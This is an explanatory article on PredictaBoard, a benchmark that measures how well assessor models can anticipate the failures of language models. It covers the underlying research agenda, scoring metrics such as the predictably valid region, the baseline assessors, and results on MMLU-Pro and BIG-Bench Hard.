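# PredictaBoard: measuring how well the failures of language models can be predicted

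## Why it matters to know in advance where an AI system will fail

PredictaBoard is a benchmark for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An ordinary benchmark reports how often a model answers correctly. PredictaBoard also measures how well one can predict, before the model answers, which questions it will get wrong. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues described the first version in *PredictaBoard*, which they posted on the preprint server arXiv in February 2025 and published that July in the Findings volume of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting.

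An *instance* is one task for a model, here a single question or prompt. *Validity* is whether the outcome on that instance is acceptable, which in PredictaBoard means only whether the answer is right (1) or wrong (0). An *assessor* is a second model that estimates the probability that the first will succeed on a given instance. It is *anticipative* if it makes the estimate before the first model has processed the instance. Assessors usually learn from records of past successes and failures, so it matters where the new questions come from. A test is *in-distribution* when its questions come from the same source as the training records and *out-of-distribution* when they come from somewhere else. Real use tends to be closer to out-of-distribution, since nobody can collect a representative sample of what users will ask in the future.

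### Keeping a system where it works

Safety engineers want to know the conditions under which a machine works so that they can use it only in those conditions. Pacchiardi and colleagues apply this idea to AI with an example of two self-driving cars. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other performs better over the conditions that drivers typically meet, but it fails at random. The owner of the first car can avoid its failures by not using it after dark or by having a human drive. This isn't possible with the second car, because its owner can't tell in advance which trips will be dangerous. The authors conclude that the first car is safer, even though it fails more often.

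Suppose that a fifth of all trips are at night, that the first car fails on half of those and never during the day, and that the second car fails on 2% of trips at any hour. Over 1,000 trips, the first car fails 100 times and the second 20. If the operator bans night driving, the first car makes its remaining 800 trips without a failure. If the operator instead cancels 200 of the second car's trips, by whatever rule, about 16 failures remain, which is still 2%. An operator who can tolerate a 2% failure rate would choose the second car and run it at night too. The more predictable system is the better choice only when the tolerable failure rate is below the error rate of the system that fails less often overall. This is common in medicine and transport but rare in drafting emails.

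*Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 position paper by Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and thirteen co-authors, gives an older example in which performance is held fixed. It describes six self-driving cars on roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. Every car has the same expected validity, 62.5%. Car A's results depend almost entirely on the bends and car B's on the fog, so a simple function of one variable predicts each car's results well. Predicting the results of cars C and D requires both variables. For E and F, no simple function of bends and fog gives good predictions, and there may be no pattern to find. A ranking by average performance would rate all six cars equally, but hardly any buyer would consider A and F equally good. The example shows that predictability is worth having when all else is equal. The stronger claim, that predictability can outweigh performance,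 requires the two-car example and the condition on tolerance.

Once an assessor marks an instance as a likely failure, an operator can refuse it, route it to a more reliable system or put a person in charge of it. Pacchiardi and colleagues also see uses in development. When people or weaker AI models supervise the training of a stronger model, an assessor could flag the prompts that tend to produce convincing but wrong answers. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find harmful inputs, could use predictions to search for them at scale.

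*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that judging a model's output is easier than predicting failure in advance, especially where safety is concerned, but says that judging outputs may still be unsuitable for reasons of cost, safety and privacy. PredictaBoard's rules go further and bar assessors from using the model's answers. An assessor that never receives an answer cannot be misled by a persuasive one, and no computation is used to answer questions that the model will predictably get wrong. The rules do allow assessors to use the model's internal activations, the numbers that its network computes while it reads the question. Assessors that use them are not strictly anticipative, because the model must start processing the question first.

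### How the agenda grew

In *Training on the Test Set*, Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) criticised evaluations for reducing thousands of individual results to aggregate figures, which don't show how a system will behave on a new problem. They introduced the assessor, a model trained on those individual results that takes descriptions of a system and a situation and returns a probability for each possible score. They wanted every deployed AI system to come with one.

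The same summer, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) reported a trial on language models in *Reject Before You Run*. The task was data wrangling, which means converting data such as dates, names and phone numbers into a uniform format. They trained a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote, to predict whether a model would succeed on a given prompt. The training data were about 194,000 results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models and a family of Google models. The forest's inputs were the size and type of the model and simple features of the prompt, such as whether it contained digits or an @ sign. On new prompts, the forest ranked a random GPT-3 success above a random GPT-3 failure about 92% of the time. GPT-3's own confidence did so 93% of the time, but obtaining it requires paying to run GPT-3 first.

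The researchers then withheld every prompt to which the forest gave less than a 1% chance of success. This removed 5,340 prompts, including 5,114 that GPT-3 got wrong (46% of all failures in the test) and 226 that it got right. The filter is an impressive way to save computation, but it would be inadequate as a safety measure. GPT-3 was right on 55% of all prompts and 69% of those that remained, so almost a third of the remaining answers were still wrong. Part of the forest's skill may also have been rather shallow, because prompts contained zero to ten worked examples, GPT-3 does much better with ten, and the forest could pick up the number from the prompt.

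*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes making the method a field of research. It defines predictability as the extent to which one can anticipate key validity indicators of AI systems and of the people and tasks around them. These indicators include correctness, safety, fairness and energy use, and the predictions can cover anything from one user's query to the state of the whole technology several years ahead. The paper argues that trust, legal liability, human control, alignment and safety all require prediction. Liability, for instance, applies to *foreseeable* risks. It adds that nobody needs to predict a system's full behaviour. A person who asks for an original speech wants to be surprised by the words, and only needs to know beforehand that the speech will follow the outline and offend nobody.

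The group published its best-known evidence a year later in *Nature*. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text transformations, and graded every instance by how hard people expect it to be. Bigger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers, but they still made errors on easy instances. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on instances of medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest difficulty. So a user who sees a model add 50-digit numbers may be wrong to conclude that it can safely add 3913 and 92.

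Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and Schellaert co-wrote all these papers and PredictaBoard, so the research agenda is largely the work of one network of researchers. It has continued since, notably with a 2026 *Nature* paper on general scales for evaluating AI.

### What "unpredictable" means

Whether car E is unpredictable, or merely awaits a cleverer forecaster, is more than a quibble, and the agenda's formal definition deals with it directly. In the simple case of a system without memory, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines unpredictability as

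$$U(b)=\min_{q\in Q_b}\ \mathrm{E}_{x,v}\big[S(q(x),v)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a situation, made up of an instance, a system and a user, and $v$ is the validity observed in it. The predictor $q$ estimates that validity as $q(x)$, and the function $S$ penalises the gap between $q(x)$ and $v$. One common choice for $S$ is the Brier score, the squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome. The symbol $\mathrm{E}$ stands for the average over all the situations that can arise and their outcomes, and $Q_b$ is the family of predictors that fit within a budget $b$ of computing power, data, memory or parameters. The unpredictability is the smallest average penalty that any predictor in $Q_b$ can achieve.

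Unpredictability is a minimum over a family of predictors, so it depends on which family is used. If the family contains only logistic curves in one variable, cars A and B are predictable and C and D are not. If two variables are allowed, C and D become predictable as well. For a fully deterministic system, a family that contained every computable function would reduce unpredictability to zero, though finding the right function could be hopeless in practice. If the outcome is partly random, unpredictability stays above zero. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is 0.7, and its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

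Sampling error aside, the loss of any particular assessor is an upper limit on how unpredictable the model is, since a better assessor may exist within the same budget. A poor predictability score could therefore mean either that the model is erratic or that the assessor is weak.

A model that is always wrong has an unpredictability of zero, just like a model that is always right. This is awkward for the claim in the abstract of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* that predictability "should be prioritised over performance", though the body of the paper looks for a balance between the two. One of its examples comes from a competition in which AI agents solved tasks from animal psychology. An agent named Sparklemotion was more accurate than one named Juohmaru but much less predictable, and the paper suggests that a plot of both qualities could favour Juohmaru. In PredictaBoard, Pacchiardi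 and colleagues want predictability considered alongside performance, not above it. They score the two together, by the share of instances on which a model is predictably valid at a chosen error rate. The two-car story supports this more modest position, but not a general priority for predictability.

### Can people, or the models themselves, do the predicting?

Assessors would be unnecessary if users could tell where a model will fail. Carlini (2023), in *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, tested this with an online game in which players predict how GPT-4 will do on various questions. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, people barely beat random guessing. Carlini warns that the game reflects GPT-4 as it was at launch and that later models probably behave differently.

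Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how such expectations form. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The researchers used 18,972 of these judgements, over questions from 79 tasks, to build a statistical model of how people generalise, and compared the expectations it produced with the real results of eight language models. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user willing to rely on a model at 50% confidence, but worst for a user who demands 99%, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a far weaker model with 7 billion parameters. People who had seen GPT-4 do well on one question trusted it too much on others.

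The reversal at 99% is small, and the expectations behind it come from a model of survey answers in which each participant had seen only one response, far fewer than a regular user sees. The underlying point does not depend on the size of the reversal, though. Vafa and colleagues prove that even if one model correctly answers everything another does, there is always some way of choosing questions for each that gives the better model the worse record. For example, one model might handle only arithmetic, while another also handles multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user may sensibly use the first only for arithmetic and trust the second with all of mathematics, and will then get more errors from the second.

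In the *Nature* study, models failed more often on instances that people expected to be harder. Yet when participants had to judge whether a model's output was correct, they often accepted wrong answers to questions that they could recognise as hard. Model errors and participants' oversights were both rare only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, where answers are straightforward to check. Schellaert concluded, in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, that supervision by users is not the solution.

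A model's own probabilities for its answers can be good predictors of whether they are correct, as GPT-3's were in the data-wrangling trial, but *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* lists reasons for not relying on them. Getting them requires running the model, and training on human preferences, which turns a raw model into a helpful assistant, has been known to spoil their calibration, the agreement between stated probability and actual success. A model could also signal doubt by declining to answer, but Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that later models often gave plausible wrong answers where early ones had produced nothing that counted as an answer. The later models also did not decline more often as questions got harder. The study left out models that use tools or extended reasoning. Zhou and colleagues later gathered dozens of examples, which they describe as anecdotal, of similar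 behaviour in OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other newer systems.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures, among other things, how often a model guesses on the questions it does not get right. In the autumn 2026 results, this rate differs widely among leading models, so a user cannot infer from a model's general strength whether it will decline a question it cannot answer. The measure is also limited because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%, much as a model that always fails is perfectly predictable.

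### Objections

Refusing a question is only safe if the fallback is better than the model's answer. The owner of a self-driving car that stays in the garage at night has to find another way home, and a patient whose question goes unanswered may be worse off than one who gets an answer that is right nine times in ten. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention redirection and human supervision as fallbacks, but their headline scores do not depend on whether either exists. They considered metrics that assign a penalty to each rejection, but decided against them because the appropriate penalty differs between applications. That is reasonable for a standard benchmark, but it leaves users to work out how much a rejection matters in their own case. The choice of fallback also matters, because a person who checks the model's answer, rather than taking over the task, is prone to the supervision errors that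 the *Nature* study recorded.

Users may also come to trust a filtered system too much. PredictaBoard acknowledges this danger, known as automation bias, which it describes as mistaking increased safety for absolute safety. It argues that system designers should take the bias into account, that user education can reduce it, and that the benefits outweigh it. It offers no measurement to support the last claim, and findings on over-reliance by the authors' colleagues give some reason to want one. The errors that pass a filter are always on questions where the assessor's estimate was high. A user who has learned that the system declines doubtful questions therefore has reason to check these answers less carefully.

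An attacker could also use an assessor that predicts failures to find a model's weak points. Pacchiardi and colleagues think assessors are still likely to reduce risk overall, because safety researchers can find and fix the weaknesses before deployment. That depends largely on whether researchers find the weaknesses before attackers do, and whether the weaknesses can be fixed. If a model's weights are public, anyone can collect results and train an assessor, and later fixes will not reach the copies already in circulation. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that future versions of the benchmark might consider whether an assessor is invertible, meaning that it can be run backwards to generate inputs that lead to a desired result. They have testing and explanation in mind, but an attacker could use invertibility too.

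Lastly, the argument is about the safety of pedestrians, while PredictaBoard's data are about exam-style questions. A wrong answer about legal history may hurt nobody, and a correct answer about how to culture a pathogen may hurt many people. An error rate also counts all mistakes equally, however much harm they do. The agenda's definition of validity is broad enough to cover safety, and Pacchiardi and colleagues say that the same framework applies to safety and alignment benchmarks, but the first version of PredictaBoard scores only correctness. Its results therefore cannot show whether harmful outputs follow patterns as learnable as those of wrong exam answers.

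## How a model and its assessor are scored together

A model that always fails is perfectly predictable, so ranking pairs only by the quality of the assessor's estimates would rank it equal to a model that is always right.

Less extreme cases have the same problem. The journal version of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in January 2026, describes a language model that sends each consumer complaint to one of five departments. The paper measures predictability as the probability that the best available predictor correctly foresees whether a complaint will reach the right department. It gives a value of 0.20 for a router that picks departments at random, but by its own definition the value should be 0.80, because such a router is wrong four times in five and a predictor can forecast failure every time. A high share of correct forecasts is therefore weak evidence that anyone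 would want to use the system.

### Scoring the model or the assessor alone

Two invented model-assessor pairs show how the usual scores differ. Models P and Q answer the same ten questions, and each has its own assessor. The table sorts each model's questions by its assessor's estimates, so the order differs. Running accuracy is the share of right answers from the top row down to a given row.

| Row | P: estimate | P: answer | P: running accuracy | Q: estimate | Q: answer | Q: running accuracy |
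|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | right | 100% | 0.95 | right | 100% |
| 2 | 0.88 | right | 100% | 0.92 | right | 100% |
| 3 | 0.85 | wrong | 67% | 0.90 | right | 100% |
| 4 | 0.80 | right | 75% | 0.85 | right | 100% |
| 5 | 0.78 | wrong | 60% | 0.80 | right | 100% |
| 6 | 0.75 | right | 67% | 0.70 | wrong | 83% |
| 7 | 0.72 | right | 71% | 0.45 | right | 86% |
| 8 | 0.70 | wrong | 63% | 0.20 | wrong | 75% |
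| 9 | 0.65 | right | 67% | 0.15 | wrong | 67% |
| 10 | 0.60 | right | 70% | 0.10 | wrong | 60% |

*Accuracy*, the share of right answers, is 0.7 for P and 0.6 for Q, so an ordinary leaderboard would put P first. Accuracy does not depend on the assessor.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the estimates and the outcomes:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i-v_i)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $q_i$ is the assessor's estimate for question $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. A perfect assessor scores 0. P's assessor scores 0.231 and Q's 0.095. To score well, an assessor must separate successes from failures and be well calibrated.

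The drawback of the Brier score is that its scale depends on how accurate the model is. Take an assessor that gives every question the same probability of success, the model's overall accuracy $c$. Its Brier score is $c(1-c)$, which is 0.21 for P, so P's actual assessor does worse than this constant prediction. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the constant prediction would score 0.0475, half the score of Q's assessor, even though it does not distinguish between questions. Brier scores are fine for comparing two assessors of the same model, but they are misleading across models.

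*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the assessor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. (The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate.) P has seven successes and three failures, which make 21 pairs. Its assessor orders ten of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.48, about as good as guessing. Q's assessor orders 23 of 24 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.96. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1 whatever the model's accuracy, so AUROC can be compared across models. However, it doesn't measure calibration. If Q's assessor divided all its estimates by ten, its AUROC would stay at 0.96, but its Brier score would worsen from 0.095 to 0.51.

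Pacchiardi and colleagues also use a correction to the Brier score that Robert Winkler proposed in 1994. *Winkler's score* compares the assessor with the constant estimate $c$:

$$\mathrm{WS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(v_i-c)^2-(v_i-q_i)^2}{\beta_i},\qquad \beta_i=\begin{cases}c^2 & \text{if } q_i\le c\\ (1-c)^2 & \text{if } q_i>c\end{cases}$$

The numerator is the constant's squared error minus the assessor's. The denominator rescales this difference so that, for any model, a perfect assessor scores 1 and the constant scores 0. P's assessor scores −0.14, which is worse than the constant, and Q's scores 0.61.

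The rescaling makes the score unstable when a model is very accurate. If $c$ is 0.9, a right answer with an estimate of 0.95 adds 0.75 points, and a wrong answer with the same estimate subtracts 9.25. One such failure cancels twelve successes, so a few questions can decide the result.

AUROC and Winkler's score are useful for comparing the assessors of different models, but they don't solve the problem of the useless model. Both are undefined for a model that never succeeds. If a model answers one question in a hundred correctly, and its assessor identifies that question with certainty, the assessor gets a perfect result on all three scores.

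### The accuracy-rejection curve

PredictaBoard's combined scores come from the *accuracy-rejection curve* (ARC), which Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar described in 2009. Each point on the curve comes from setting a threshold, rejecting every question whose estimate falls below it, and calculating the model's accuracy on the rest. Raising the threshold step by step traces the curve, which plots accuracy against the rejection rate. It starts at the model's overall accuracy, with nothing rejected, and by convention ends at 100% accuracy when every question is rejected, because none remain for the model to get wrong.

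A good assessor makes the curve climb early. Q's accuracy rises from 60% to 86% after the three lowest-scored questions are rejected, and to 100% after five. P's accuracy goes from 70% to 71% after three rejections and falls to 60% after five, because its assessor rejects right answers as readily as wrong ones.

The *predictably valid region* (PVR) is the largest share of questions that a user can accept while errors stay within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$:

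$$\mathrm{PVR}(\varepsilon)=\max_{t}\left\{\frac{\#\{i: q_i\ge t\}}{n}\;:\;\text{error rate on these questions}\le\varepsilon\right\}$$

Here $t$ is the threshold, and # counts the questions that reach it. PredictaBoard reports the PVR at tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. In the table, the first row from the bottom with a high enough running accuracy gives the PVR. At 20% tolerance, this is row 7 for Q and row 2 for P.

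The *area under the ARC* (AUARC) averages accuracy over all rejection rates and needs no tolerance. The results for both pairs are:

| Score | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.095 |
| AUROC | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Winkler's score | −0.14 | 0.61 |
| AUARC | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| PVR at 20% tolerance | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| PVR at 10% tolerance | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| PVR at 5% tolerance | 0.2 | 0.5 |

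Q is less accurate than P, but a user who accepts a 20% error rate can give Q seven out of ten questions and P only two.

Both combined scores depend heavily on the model. Even with a perfect assessor, a model of accuracy $c$ can reach a PVR of at most $c/(1-\varepsilon)$, or 1 if that is smaller. For Q at 20% tolerance this limit is 0.75, but with only ten questions Q can reach at most 0.7. One therefore needs the assessor-only scores to tell whether a low PVR is due to the model, the assessor or both.

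The AUARC depends even more on the model's accuracy. With a perfect assessor, a model as accurate as Q would have an AUARC of about 0.91 on a large test. A model that is right 92% of the time would score higher even with an assessor that guesses, because its curve would stay near 0.92. The AUARC also gives rejection rates of 5% and 95% the same weight, though few people would run a model at 95%. It is sensitive to the top of the list, since a wrong answer in first place lowers nearly the whole curve, while one in last place lowers only the start. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend the PVR where safety matters and a user can name a tolerance, and that seems right.

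The PredictaBoard website labels the PVR by the accuracy required, not the error tolerated, so its "0.8 PVR" is the PVR at 20% tolerance. Rejection and acceptance are also easy to confuse. In what appears to be the same illustration of two systems, the website gives System A the larger PVR at 20% tolerance, but in the paper's caption System A rejects 80% of questions and System B rejects 60%, which would give System B the larger PVR.

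### Ranking, calibration and the validity envelope

The ARC depends only on the order of the estimates. If Q's assessor divided them all by ten, the PVR at 20% tolerance would still be 0.7, and only the threshold would change, from 0.45 to 0.045. This change is harmless if the user knows the right threshold, but a user who takes the estimates at face value and accepts only those above 0.8 would reject everything.

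If an assessor's estimates are well calibrated, a user can set the threshold at the success rate they need, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out. This choice is cautious, because most accepted questions will have estimates above the threshold. For Q, a threshold of 0.8 accepts five questions, and Q gets all of them right, although accepting seven would still have met the 20% tolerance. The PVR does not reward calibration, but a competition at NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference, does so by using a score based on the Brier score.

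The Predictable AI agenda has its own definition of the region in which a system is fit for use, and that definition does include the quality of the estimates. The *validity envelope*, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines it, is the largest subset of situations that meets two conditions:

$$\mathrm{E}_{x}\big[q(x)\big]\ge\omega\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{E}_{x,v}\big[S(q(x),v)\big]\le\sigma$$

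The first condition requires the average estimate in the subset to be at least $\omega$. The second requires the average penalty $S$ for wrong estimates, such as the Brier score, to be at most $\sigma$. The second condition is necessary because the first depends only on the assessor's estimates, so an overconfident assessor could satisfy it even if the model always failed.

P shows the two conditions at work. Let $\omega$ be 0.8 and $\sigma$ be 0.16, which is the Brier score that an honest estimate of 0.8 gets on average. P's top seven questions have an average estimate of 0.81 and pass the first condition, though P gets only five of them right. Their Brier score is 0.22, so they fail the second, and the largest slice from the top of the list that passes both has two questions. For Q it has six, one fewer than the PVR allows, because adding the seventh brings the average estimate down to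 just under 0.8. (The definition permits any subset, not only slices from the top. On a finite test that would allow one to pick out the right answers in hindsight, which is no help to an operator.)

The PVR replaces the average estimate with the observed error rate, so it doesn't need the limit on the penalty. It is also easier to use, because the user chooses one number instead of two. However, it describes only the questions on which the benchmark measured the errors, and in real use nobody knows the error rate in advance.

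### Models that are already accurate enough

If a model makes errors on fewer than 20% of all questions, the user can accept every answer, so its PVR at 20% tolerance is 1. This is true even if the assessor's scores are random or rank the questions backwards.

This has become normal for leading models on MMLU-Pro, a collection of about 12,000 exam questions with ten answer options that PredictaBoard uses for its main test. The best model in PredictaBoard's first version was right 75% of the time. As of late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview first with 89.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 second with 89.5%, though neither is its maker's latest model.

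The score at 10% tolerance is also close to losing its meaning. A model with 89.8% accuracy has an error rate of 10.2%. If its assessor rejects 1% of all questions, and the model fails on 30% of those, the error rate on the rest falls to 10%, for a PVR of 0.99. Only the 5% tolerance is still a real test for such a model. A perfect assessor would give it a PVR of about 0.95, while one that guesses would, barring luck, leave it near zero.

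A user who accepts 20% errors doesn't need an assessor for such a model. But a PVR of 1 is no evidence that the model's failures are predictable, and a leaderboard at that tolerance would have many ties. The benchmark needs harder questions or stricter tolerances, though strict tolerances take a lot of testing to verify.

### Thresholds and small samples

Pacchiardi and colleagues calculate the PVR with whichever threshold gives the best result on the questions being scored, but a user has to choose a threshold before seeing new questions. The PVR is therefore somewhat optimistic, especially when few questions pass. For example, P's PVR of 0.2 comes from two right answers at the top of the list, and an assessor that ordered the ten questions at random would put two right answers there 47% of the time.

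Chance also makes the curve uneven. At a tolerance of 15%, Q can accept seven questions with one error (14%), but not six with one error (17%). A user shouldn't rely much on a threshold that meets the tolerance when slightly stricter ones don't. It is safer to choose the threshold on one set of questions and report the share accepted and the error rate on another, which is possible because PredictaBoard provides both a validation set and a test set.

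Even with a threshold fixed in advance, the error rate on a small accepted set is uncertain. Five errors in 100 accepted questions give an observed rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%, so the result does not establish that the true rate is below 10%.

Showing that an error rate is very low takes a lot of data. If a model makes no errors on $n$ accepted questions, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is about $3/n$, so supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 accepted questions with no errors. PredictaBoard's out-of-distribution test has 5,761 questions, so a pair would have to accept more than half of them and get every one right. Even one failure in a thousand would be far too many for a car that has to detect pedestrians. Pacchiardi and colleagues want to add stricter tolerances in future versions because very low error rates matter when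 failures could be catastrophic, but those tolerances will need much larger tests. These calculations also assume that future questions resemble the test questions, which no number of test questions can guarantee.

### Putting a price on rejections

Setting a tolerance means treating all error rates below it as equally good and minimising rejections, however harmful they are. The alternative is to weigh rejections against errors. The cost-based measures that Pacchiardi and colleagues considered, taken from a 2024 survey by Hendrickx and colleagues, do this by setting the cost of a rejection relative to that of an error and adding up the total at a fixed threshold.

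Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of $r$, and each model uses the threshold that minimizes its total penalty. When $r$ is 0.2, Q accepts five questions and rejects five, for a total of 1, while P accepts two and rejects eight, for a total of 1.6. When $r$ is 0.8, P answers everything and makes three errors, for a total of 3, while Q accepts seven questions, with one error and three rejections, for a total of 3.4. Their totals are equal when $r$ is 2/3, with Q better below that value and P better above it.

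The PVR, which Pacchiardi and colleagues regard as a special case of the cost-based measures, cannot show this reversal because it puts Q ahead at all three tolerances. Someone choosing a model for a particular job usually has some idea of what a rejection costs, and can work out the total from PredictaBoard's question-by-question results. That total should also include the cost of the assessor. None of PredictaBoard's scores include it, though Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that later versions could limit how much an assessor costs to run relative to its model.

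## How the benchmark is run and what it found

PredictaBoard mostly uses answers that language models have already given. Pacchiardi and colleagues collected question-by-question results for 41 models. Entrants train an assessor on some of these results and test it on others, so they don't need to run a language model unless the assessor needs its activations.

### The questions and the models

The main dataset is MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in subjects from biology and engineering to business and law. PredictaBoard uses 11,383 of the questions (the full set has 12,032, according to Mercor's *MMLU-Pro*), divided into fixed training, validation and test splits. An entrant trains an assessor on the training split and uses the validation split to choose between versions of it. The chosen version's scores on the test split are the in-distribution result. For the out-of-distribution result,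 the entrant applies the same assessor, without retraining, to the 5,761 questions of BIG-Bench Hard. Suzgun and colleagues compiled that dataset in 2022 from tasks on which earlier language models had scored below the average human rater. Many are short reasoning puzzles, such as keeping track of objects that people swap or working out who is telling the truth.

Results for 38 of the 41 models come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, for which the company Hugging Face tested openly available models. These 38 models have between 410 million and 95 billion parameters, and many are variants that other developers made from Llama, Mistral or Qwen models. Four are modified copies of the same Mistral model, so the sample is less diverse than 41 unrelated models would be. The other three models are the May 2024 and August 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. Their results come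 from the MMLU-Pro repository and don't include BIG-Bench Hard, so the most accurate models are missing from the out-of-distribution test.

Both full-size versions of GPT-4o answered 75.6% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. The median model scored 32%, and the weakest two scored about 11%, roughly what guessing among ten options would give. The gap between GPT-4o and the other models reflects differences in testing as well as ability. The leaderboard, which tested the other models, counted whichever option a model gave the highest probability. MMLU-Pro's creators, who tested GPT-4o, let models reason in writing first, which can raise scores significantly, according to Codesota's *MMLU-Pro*.

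### The rules and how to enter

An assessor may use the model's activations on the question but not its output. The two differ little when the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, because a simple calculation on the last activations gives the probability of each letter, and so the answer. The rule restricts assessors more when the model reasons at length before answering, because the activations on the question then come well before the answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that PredictaBoard could in principle accept a model's own confidence as an assessor, and that a later version could admit "verifiers", which judge finished answers.

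To test a new language model, users run it on both datasets, record which answers are right and train the supplied assessors on those records. They can also train a new assessor on the existing records of the 41 models, or enter a new model and a new assessor together. The code and results are on GitHub. Pacchiardi and colleagues also keep a copy of the data on Hugging Face, where users must log in and accept conditions before downloading it.

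### The baseline assessors

The assessors that come with PredictaBoard use only the text of the question. This makes them weaker than they could be, but it also lets the same code work for any model, including GPT-4o, whose activations OpenAI does not release.

Each baseline first turns the question into numbers in one of four ways. The simplest counts the words in it. Word2Vec represents each word by a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. FastText does the same but also uses fragments of words, which helps with rare words. The most elaborate, OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-large, represents the whole text at once.

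A classifier then learns to turn these numbers into a probability of success. Two of the three classifiers are logistic regressions, which add up weighted features and convert the sum into a probability. They differ in how they penalise large weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues call them l1 and l2, after two standard penalties, but their table of settings swaps the two penalties, so the labels may be the wrong way round. The third is XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Four representations, three classifiers and 41 models give 492 pairs, or 456 on BIG-Bench Hard, where GPT-4o is not included. The team also fine-tuned small language models as assessors but left them out of the paper because they weren't competitive.

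### Results on MMLU-Pro

Most of the baselines did little better than guessing, and some did worse. Only a few came near an AUROC of 0.7 or a Winkler's score of 0.15. The Winkler's score is 0 for a constant estimate and 1 for a perfect assessor. No text representation was consistently best. XGBoost had lower Winkler's scores than the logistic regressions, which suggests that its estimates were poorly calibrated.

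The table gives the PVR of some of the leading pairs, all of which use OpenAI's embeddings. The last row shows what a perfect assessor could achieve for GPT-4o, given its accuracy of 75.6%.

| Model | Assessor | PVR at 20% tolerance | PVR at 10% | PVR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May) | Logistic regression, l2 | 0.848 | 0.192 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o (August) | Logistic regression, l2 | 0.808 | 0.222 | 0.000 |
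| GPT-4o (August) | Logistic regression, l1 | 0.788 | 0.162 | 0.051 |
| GPT-4o (August) | XGBoost | 0.788 | 0.051 | 0.010 |
| Tess 2.5.2 (72B) | Logistic regression, l2 | 0.242 | 0.061 | 0.030 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | Logistic regression, l1 | 0.232 | 0.051 | 0.020 |
| GPT-4o | Perfect | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The results look good at 20% tolerance, but GPT-4o is already close to 80% accurate, so its assessor only has to find enough failures to close a gap of four or five points. At 10% tolerance the best pair can accept 22% of the questions, where a perfect assessor would allow 84%, and at 5% it can accept almost none. Pacchiardi and colleagues report that at stricter tolerances the PVR is near zero for every assessor. The results look better when measured by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. The best pairs reach 0.85, a little under halfway from the 0.76 GPT-4o would get with an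 assessor that guessed to the 0.97 it would get with a perfect one.

A different pair leads at each tolerance, which Pacchiardi and colleagues find interesting, but the differences among the GPT-4o pairs are too small to conclude much from. Every PVR in the paper is a multiple of 1/99, so the team seems to have checked each curve at 100 evenly spaced rejection rates. The lead of 0.222 over 0.192 is three of these steps, and a pair with a PVR of 0.000 could still have a safe region covering less than 1% of the questions. The question numbers in the paper go up to 2,162, which suggests a test split of a little over 2,000 questions. If so, the best result at 5% tolerance is based on about 110 questions and about five errors, and the true error rate could easily be twice as high.

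Pacchiardi and colleagues also rank the 492 pairs by their PVR on the test split, and list the top five at each tolerance. A user would have to choose a pair on the validation split, and so should expect a somewhat lower PVR.

### Results on BIG-Bench Hard

Out of distribution, the AUROCs ranged from roughly 0.35 to 0.60, so some assessors ranked questions worse than chance. Calibration deteriorated more than ranking did. The highest PVR was 0.495 at 20% tolerance and 0.040 at 10%, and no pair scored above zero at 5%.

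The absence of GPT-4o explains only part of this drop. Llama 3.1 70B was right more often on BIG-Bench Hard (68%) than on MMLU-Pro (56%), which by itself should raise its PVR. Yet its PVR at 20% tolerance was 0.232 with the assessor listed for it on MMLU-Pro, and 0.111 and 0.091 with the two listed for it on BIG-Bench Hard.

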